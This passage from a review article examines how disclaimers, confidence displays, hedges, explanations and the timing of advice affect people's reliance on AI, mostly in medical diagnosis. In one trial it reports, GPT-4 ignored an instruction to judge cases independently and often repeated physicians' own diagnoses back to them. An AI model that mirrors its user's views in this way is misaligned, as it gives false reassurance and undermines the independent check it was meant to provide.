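Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, the students averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier experiments on advice. A warning could have a larger effect on people who follow advice more readily, as Choudhury's participants did.

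The trial's title is also stronger than its data justify. The odds ratio for changing a diagnosis was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the results would also fit a notice that roughly halved or doubled the odds of switching. And because the cases were ambiguous by design, no switch was right or wrong, so the trial could measure how much the students relied on the advice but not how well they used it.

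### Less reliance or better reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with known answers, which let them separate the two. They recruited 400 people online and gave each four questions. Two were hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The other two asked for the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. They were shown advice chosen at random from good and bad versions, so its accuracy did not reflect GPT-4o's own accuracy.

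A control group saw the plain advice, and three other groups saw altered versions. For the first group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it, since the model might not know the full context. For the second, coloured highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability. For the third, the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to work out the recommendation themselves.

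Bo and colleagues analysed only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as followed in the table if the participant's answer moved more than halfway towards it.

| Form of the advice | LSAT: helpful advice followed | LSAT: unhelpful advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
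| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

Every alteration reduced the share of unhelpful advice that people followed, although several of the reductions were small enough to be chance. In most cases, people also followed less of the helpful advice. This was clearest with the implicit answers to the jar questions, where people followed less advice of both kinds and were no more likely to follow helpful advice than unhelpful advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share of helpful advice followed fell from 91% to 67%, a drop too large to be chance.

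The disclaimer on the LSAT questions was the exception, since people followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the share of helpful advice that people follow by the share of unhelpful advice that they follow, so a score of 1 means that people follow both equally often. The score was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer. This was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons of that score, counting the three ways the researchers scored the jars. The p-value was 0.04, and the researchers did not correct for running many tests, so the result could easily be luck. On the jars, the disclaimer had no significant effect on the score.

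None of the alterations made people's final answers significantly more accurate. On the LSAT questions, accuracy across all the groups rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always sided with whoever was right, themselves or the model. People's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. In the disclaimer group, however, when people followed LSAT advice, their confidence rose less if the advice was bad.

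Reducing reliance in general is worthwhile only if the advice is wrong often enough. On the LSAT questions, highlighting led people to reject 14 more of every 100 pieces of helpful advice and 18 more of every 100 pieces of unhelpful advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, highlighting does more good than harm only when the advice is unhelpful in more than about 44% of disagreements. Half of the advice in this experiment was bad, but a current medical model would be wrong much less often. The threshold would be lower if following a wrong answer did more damage than ignoring a right one.

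The disclaimer also added the least time of the three. People who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the control group did, whereas the implicit answers nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the jar questions. But each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that alert fatigue could weaken its effect with long use. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes the same risk for warnings that appear on every output regardless of the topic or the danger.

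### Warnings about health in particular

A longer and more specific warning can create doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line notice with a set of cards, each describing one risk of LLMs and giving an example from a health conversation. Of the 500 US adults who took part, 116 saw only the notice and 384 read the cards first. All of them then looked at the same five chatbot conversations on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

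People who read the cards trusted LLMs less for health information than those who saw only the notice, averaging 2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about LLMs in general. Explaining why LLMs make such errors had no clear additional effect. The cards also made people less likely to prefer an LLM over a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship.

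However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on an LLM. Average confidence was slightly lower with the cards, at 3.85 compared with 3.97, but the difference could be due to chance. In exploratory analyses, the cards were associated with greater confidence among people who knew more about AI. People who knew less lost more trust in LLMs but gained no confidence in their own judgement. They had trusted LLMs most to begin with, so the cards may have corrected excessive trust.

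The experiment measured scepticism, but participants did not have to check an answer or make a medical decision. The researchers also did not vary whether the chatbot's answers were right, so it is unclear whether the lower trust better matched the chatbot's accuracy. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card and then rate its importance, which gave the cards an advantage that few products could provide.

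Disclaimers can make a text seem more credible. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific texts attributed to AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer had no effect, but longer ones raised credibility ratings, whether they described the AI's strengths or its limitations. This may be because readers take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty, as *The Transparency Trap* suggests.

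### How often disclaimers appear

Counts of disclaimers vary widely, mostly because researchers define them differently. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded advice to see a doctor. They put 500 common medical questions to LLMs released from 2022 onwards, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

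The 2022 figure is shaky because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even in 2022, that model put disclaimers on only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 81% of its mental health answers. The 2025 figure averages four models, two of which gave no disclaimers at all. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for individual models don't support that figure. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash put disclaimers on 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. Averaging the four models gives about 10%.

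With a broader definition, almost every answer contains some caution. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, analysed 908 answers that four LLMs gave in July 2025 to real patients' questions. In 97% of them, the model advised consulting a professional. The advice was more pressing when the question was more urgent, and all but four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions at least recommended seeing a doctor. The models were less consistent in advising patients to go immediately. GPT-4o did so in only 23 of its 227 answers. Two of those were to low-urgency questions, so at most 21 of its 40 answers to high-urgency questions included this advice.

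The newest count comes from Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, who collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models.

| Study | Questions | Explicit disclaimer | Advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | General medical | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis | Patients' undiagnosed symptoms | Not counted separately | 97% |
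| Flathers and colleagues | Mental health | 11% | 85% |

Mental health answers contained disclaimers more often than most other kinds of answers in the earlier study too, so the 11% does not show that disclaimers are returning. Rates also varied widely between models. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models almost never included one, and xAI's Grok 4.6 included one in about 40% of its answers to patients and caregivers. The 85% figure for advice to see a professional is less certain, because human coders found such advice in only 74% of the answers they checked.

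The answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. When Flathers and colleagues wrote a case as a clinician's note, 66% of answers recommended a professional and 6% included a disclaimer. When they wrote the same case in the words of a patient or caregiver, the figures were 95% and 14%.

These studies sent questions to the models directly, so they missed any notice that a company shows elsewhere on the screen. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a 2026 Guardian investigation, Gregory found no disclaimer when Google's AI summaries first presented medical advice above the search results. The version in the Irish Examiner adds that a warning appeared only after the user clicked "Show more", below all the additional advice and in a smaller, lighter font. A reader who stopped after the first few lines would not have seen it. Google had said that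 its summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice.

### Where a disclaimer could still help

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher whom Gregory interviewed, argues that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and prompt them to think more critically. The experiments provide only limited support for this, but disclaimers are so easy to add that even a small benefit could justify them.

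A warning could also have a small effect on average but a large one among the few people who most need care. Suppose 5% of people asking a chatbot about symptoms need urgent care, and a warning persuades an extra 20% of them to seek it but changes nothing for anyone else. The share of all users who seek care would rise by one percentage point, say from 15% to 16%. A trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and all the experiments described here were far smaller. Yet among a million users, the warning would lead 10,000 more people who need urgent care to seek it.

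It is not known whether warnings work better in urgent cases. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared riskier with less risky subjects in the same design. There is some evidence that a warning can lead people to seek help. Reis cites an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

More specific information also looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors and relied on it more appropriately in all three tasks. For the patient on warfarin, the equivalent would be a warning that the chatbot often misses drug interactions, with a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. She would then know which answer to doubt and how to check it, whereas "AI can make mistakes" leaves her to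 work out both. A model can also express its uncertainty within the answer.

Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting them makes sense, but putting one on every answer could defeat the purpose, because a reader who sees the same caution on a question about dry skin and one about chest pain has little reason to take the second more seriously. Reis notes that frequent referrals could also send people to a doctor unnecessarily, and most of the low-urgency questions in that study drew a plain recommendation to see one.

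### Safety and liability

Companies also display disclaimers to limit their legal liability. For that purpose, it may be enough to show that the warning was on the screen. Preventing an injury also requires the reader to complete all the later steps, and a record that the warning appeared doesn't show whether they did.

Disclaimers also seem to offer limited legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading advice, and several courts that penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations an AI had invented. The courts treated the invented citations as a failure to check. One public database had listed 1,434 cases of AI-fabricated legal material by May 2026. It doesn't record how many filings lawyers checked properly, so it gives no error rate, but it shows that fabrications keep getting past people whose job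 includes verifying their sources.

Doctors are in a similar position. Reis notes that they remain legally liable for what happens to a patient whether or not they used AI, so a notice telling them to check the output doesn't add to their duty. It also doesn't give them more time to check.

A company's marketing can also undermine its own warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts the disclaimer usually markets the product too, and that promoting a tool as reliable or vetted encourages people to treat its answers as checked.

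## Do confidence displays and explanations help people catch errors?

Unlike a general notice that AI can make mistakes, a confidence display marks some answers as more doubtful than others, so a reader with little time knows where to look. If a model suggests pneumonia after examining a chest X-ray, for example, the screen could indicate how likely that answer is to be right with a percentage ("pneumonia, 72%"), a colour such as amber, or a verbal hedge ("I'm not sure, but this looks like pneumonia"). It could also show an explanation, such as a written rationale or a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. With an explanation, the reader has to work out how likely the answer is to be right.

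### Calibrated but unhelpful

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, for example if the outputs it marks 90% sure are right 90% of the time. The three hypothetical models below each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Invented model | Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 800 | 760 (95%) | Yes |
| A | 70% | 200 | 140 (70%) | Yes |
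| B | 90% | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | Yes |
| C | 99% | 800 | 760 (95%) | No, overconfident |
| C | 90% | 200 | 140 (70%) | No, overconfident |

To catch errors, people need a display that separates sound outputs from doubtful ones, and calibration does not guarantee that. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it shows the same confidence for every output, so its display can't help anyone find an error. Model C's confidence scores are too high, but they separate sound outputs from doubtful ones exactly as well as Model A's. A reader who had learned to treat C's 90% as a warning would be no worse off than with Model A.

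Suppose a hospital marks the 200 least certain of Model A's 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and these include 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Without the marks, users check every output and catch half the errors, so they miss 50. With the marks, they catch 90% of the marked errors but stop checking the other outputs. They then miss six marked errors and all 40 unmarked ones, for a total of 46. That is only slightly better, though users have 800 fewer outputs to check.

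If the display marks only half the wrong outputs, five marked errors and 50 unmarked ones pass, 55 in total, so the display does net harm. This could happen even if the display were perfectly calibrated, with 75% confidence for the doubtful outputs and about 94% for the others. With these catch rates, a display has to mark at least 56% of the errors to break even.

The result depends heavily on what users do with the unmarked outputs. If they still caught a quarter of the errors in those outputs, they would miss 36 errors with the first display and about 43 with the second, fewer in both cases than with no display.

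### Confidence that barely varies

LLMs will state a confidence value if asked, but that value may reveal little about which answers are wrong. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models that accept images and text. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis out of five. They agreed with a panel of dermatologists more often when their ratings were higher, but less often than the ratings implied. On a subset of 318 cases, each model gave its leading diagnosis nearly the same rating every time, averaging 4.1 to 4.2, however difficult the case.

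These models have the faults of both B and C. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would not send many of the cases that the dermatologists were unsure about.

People may also disregard the confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. But physicians can respond to some signals of reliability, as they did to the cues in the second trial by Qazi's team.

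### Hedges in words

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested verbal hedges on 404 people recruited online. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

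| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which chance could explain.

People without the AI did at least as well as any other group. They searched the web about 93% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's plain answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people without it answered correctly 64.7% of the time, while those who saw its plain answers did so 33.0% of the time. The AI's answers had evidently replaced searches that would often have found the correct answer.

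Kim and colleagues added hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so people could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. First-person hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, ten points more than with plain answers. People in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as with plain answers. So, unlike users in the worked example, neither group did worse on unhedged errors. But these comparisons were exploratory, and eight questions may be too few for people to learn to skip checking unhedged answers.

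The same figures can be used to estimate when a hedge is worth adding. In the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 8.4 points higher if it hedged. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 3.0 points lower if it hedged. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, a hedge helps on balance only when the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Random hedging by a model that is wrong 5% of the time would therefore do more harm than good, so the hedges have to fall on answers that are unusually likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words also made people less likely to follow some of the good advice.

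First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Their average willingness score was 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for plain answers. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave the hedges out.

### Percentages shown to clinicians

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, saw breast ultrasound images with diagnoses from a model that was right 81% of the time. In most rounds, the screen also gave the model's probability for each diagnosis. When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probabilities. People should respond this way if the model is more often wrong when its highest probability is low.

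The results don't support the researchers' further conclusion that high confidence values raised trust and caused over-reliance, which lowered accuracy. Trust rose only slightly with high values, and the rise could be due to chance. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high values (p = 0.02) and 8.7 points lower with low values (p = 0.68). It would be odd for only the smaller drop to be significant, so the two p-values may have been swapped. Switching them back would make the two estimates about equally precise, as they are for trust and agreement. The significant drop would then be the one with low values, perhaps because the model was least sure about the hardest images.

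Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. The 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each assessed three examinations of arms or hands. They saw the plain images first, then heatmaps, and finally the AI's verdict on whether there was any pathology, with a percentage.

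| Participants | AI's verdict | Accuracy before AI | After heatmap | After verdict and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Students and radiographers gained about the same amount when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and radiographers lost 4.3. Mammogram readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed the same pattern. Students were also more likely than radiographers to say the AI's verdict had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%).

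These figures are rough. The wrong-verdict rows are based on only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and about 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. Still, both groups ended up more accurate overall than they began, even though the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. The AI tended to be right on the examinations that people found hardest.

The AI reported 99.3% confidence that one examination showed no pathology when it did, and it was wrong about another with 65% confidence. Rainey and colleagues did not compare how people responded to the two figures, and everyone saw a percentage with each verdict, so it is unclear whether showing high confidence in a wrong diagnosis did extra harm. A trial could test this by showing all its clinicians the same wrong diagnosis, with 65% confidence for half of them and 99% for the other half.

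### More confident, no more accurate

A display can also change how sure clinicians feel, which affects whether they ask a colleague or order another test. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied software that underlines sentences in a child's notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without.

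Participants' confidence averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, although Leroy and colleagues call the difference in confidence significant in their discussion (p = 0.058). Participants were no less confident when the software was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31). Trainees made only four decisions with the software when it was wrong, and they got all four wrong.

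By mistake, the notes for a child whom the researchers called River still contained a sentence saying that River had autism. The software suggested the opposite. Two of the six participants who saw the suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the notes without it. The groups differed by only one person, but seven of the 12 participants did not make the right decision even though the notes stated the diagnosis.

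Other studies have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When an explanation was added, accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, although their confidence had risen. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reread mammograms with AI help changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification in only 9.7%. None of them reread the images without AI, so a second look alone might have had the same effect.

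Any test that records both confidence and correctness can measure overconfidence with a simple index. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* subtracts average accuracy from average confidence, giving a score between −1 and +1. A clinician who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time scores +0.2. If the score rises when the display is switched on, clinicians' confidence has risen relative to their accuracy.

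### Heatmaps and a biased model

Explanations could expose an error even when the model reports high confidence, by showing that it relied on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the 457 US clinicians discussed earlier, who did worse with biased advice. Each clinician assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, some without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

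Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

| AI shown | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
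|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2). The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians doing worse than without AI. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means. It highlights the parts of the image that influenced the model, but clinicians have to infer how the model interpreted them.

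In the study by Rainey and colleagues, students' accuracy on X-rays that showed pathology fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the AI's heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw its verdict. A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of a bone may draw attention away from the fracture.

A heatmap may not describe the model accurately. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) distinguishes models simple enough to inspect directly from those that need a second method to approximate their reasoning afterwards. In one of its examples, researchers applied the same explanation method to three models that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three models were more than 82% accurate, but the method highlighted partly different brain regions for each.

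The wider evidence on explanations is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a type of heatmap did not improve accuracy significantly (88.5%). Some favourable results come from studies that could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only correct advice.

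Explanations might still help people accept correct advice. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. It detected more of them than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomised trial the alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, and some researchers think reasons would have made dispatchers more willing to act. Nobody has tested this, and the software's many false alarms may have put dispatchers off instead.

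### Written rationales

The format of an LLM's explanation can affect how accurately doctors diagnose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer.

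Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. Their own figures point to a different cause.

| Format | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a short answer. They followed more of its right diagnoses with the reasoning, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned (80% of cases against 75%). An analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in every format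 or wrong in every format.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but when the model supplied the list, they followed its first choice in most of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to members of the public. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance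 on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that explanations and confidence signals often accompanied better use of AI, but some studies linked highly reassuring explanations and time pressure to over-reliance.

### Making errors cheaper to find

Sources may help where rationales don't because they make answers quicker to check. In Lijo's model, the rate of missed errors is proportional to the average time needed to find one. If a link to the relevant passage cut that time from five minutes to one, and nothing else changed, the number of wrong outputs missed would fall from about 85 in every 10,000 to about 17.

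A persuasive rationale doesn't change how long it takes to check an answer, but it may convince readers that errors are rarer than they are, which leads them to check less. A rationale from the model that made the mistake also isn't independent evidence, just as the barcode scan wasn't in the Septra case. A fluent paragraph about why ibuprofen is safe gives the patient on warfarin nothing to compare it with, while a link to the official list of warfarin's interactions lets her find the warning in a minute.

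Some rationales make checking easier because they mention details the reader can look up, such as the invented electromyogram in Qazi's trial. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. On 11 occasions, someone reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and on seven of these they had checked sources. One participant had accepted its answer to a puzzle about a Go board until they saw from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But on four of the 30 occasions when people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

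People also have to open the sources. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, Kim and colleagues recorded link clicks for only about a third of the answers with links, though participants reported using the links about twice as often. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it. A source reassures such a reader in the same way a rationale does, so an irrelevant or invented source could do as much harm.

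Sources help people check only what an answer includes. If a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen doesn't mention bleeding, a patient on warfarin may still take the drug, even if every link in the answer is accurate.

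## Does it matter when the advice appears and what happens by default?

Designers can change how advice looks by adding hedges, percentages and links, but they can also change when it appears and what happens if nobody responds to it. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. She may have a blood clot and need care the same day. An AI system could come into the doctor's work at any of four points, each with its own typical failure.

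| Where the AI comes in | What the doctor sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doctor has judged | "Probable muscle strain" above the patient's message | The doctor starts from the AI's wrong answer and looks no further |
| After the doctor has judged | The message alone, then the AI's opinion | The doctor decides it is a strain and keeps that answer when the AI suggests a clot |
| As a draft reply | A finished message advising rest | The doctor sends it |
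| As a filter | Nothing yet, because the software has filed the message as routine | Nobody reads it in time |

A model's opinion shown beside a message has no effect until the doctor acts on it. Sending a draft takes one click, which is less work than correcting it. A filter's mistake takes effect without anyone doing anything.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

People tend to stay close to the first answer they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor may anchor on the AI's answer if it appears first, or on their own if they answer before seeing it.

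*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) randomised 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, to see GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and Gallo had used when they found that access to GPT-4 barely helped. This time GPT-4 had a long custom prompt. The model listed its own diagnoses and next steps, set them beside the physician's, and criticised both.

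| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | Not compared |
| AI after the physician | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI before the physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not compared |

Physicians clearly did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its advice first or second. The AI-first group scored three points higher than the AI-second group, but that difference could be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (interval from 1.1 to 16). It may also have been faster. The AI-second group averaged 723 seconds a case, excluding six physicians who did not follow the instructions.

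The order also changed the AI's answers. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* quotes an instruction for the model to analyse the case independently, "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but the model often failed to do so. In a sample of 29 cases where the model had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time. Everett and colleagues found that all three matched only 3% of the time when the model wrote its list without seeing the physician's.

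A physician who asked for a second opinion therefore often got their own opinion back. About 97% of that group said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, and some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own answers repeated. It is unclear whether seeing the physician's answers made the model's lists worse, because the 87% score for the AI alone comes from cases where it had not seen them. A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding the physician's answer until the model has finished its own, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

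The trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because the advice contained no planted errors and anchoring on a model that outscores the physicians usually helps. Even so, after seeing the AI's opinion, physicians in the AI-second group did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and better in 52.

An earlier experiment does distinguish between right and wrong advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight had to record their own reading first. The table covers findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the right answer is most certain.

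| When the AI's assessment appeared | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| After the radiologist's own reading | 94% | 66% |

Reading the X-ray first seems to have protected radiologists somewhat against wrong advice, but also to have reduced the benefit of right advice. The differences are small and there were few participants, so chance could explain them. If the measured differences are accurate, showing the AI's advice first produces fewer errors unless the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. But this comparison gives every error equal weight. Anchoring was weakest on findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists looked more carefully at those regardless of the AI's advice.

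Veterinary radiologists who read the X-ray first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 assessments, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The physicians in Everett's study were much more willing to revise, perhaps because their system flagged each disagreement and gave arguments about it, and because they had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers, which the veterinary radiologists did not have to do.

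People who form a judgement before seeing the advice may also show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing view. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's triage recommendation when it matched their own judgement. If people accept advice mainly when it agrees with them, it will not correct many of their mistakes.

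### The AI as second reader

Hospitals often have two people read the same scan, so that the second can catch what the first missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) gave an AI that second role. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill. A small one may show on an X-ray only as a faint line.

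In April 2026, 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye each looked at 20 chest X-rays online. Ten showed a pneumothorax, and five of those were subtle. For each X-ray, the physicians said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then looked again with the AI's marking and said whether they would order a CT scan, which would settle the question.

Physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times in the subtle cases. After seeing the AI's marking, they ordered a CT in 211 of those cases (62%). The share of subtle cases either spotted or sent for a CT rose from 55% to 85%. The AI therefore helped catch many initial misses, but in the other 38% of these misses the physician saw a correct marking and still ordered no scan. Some of those physicians may have believed the AI and thought a scan unnecessary, so 38% is an upper limit on how often physicians ignored it.

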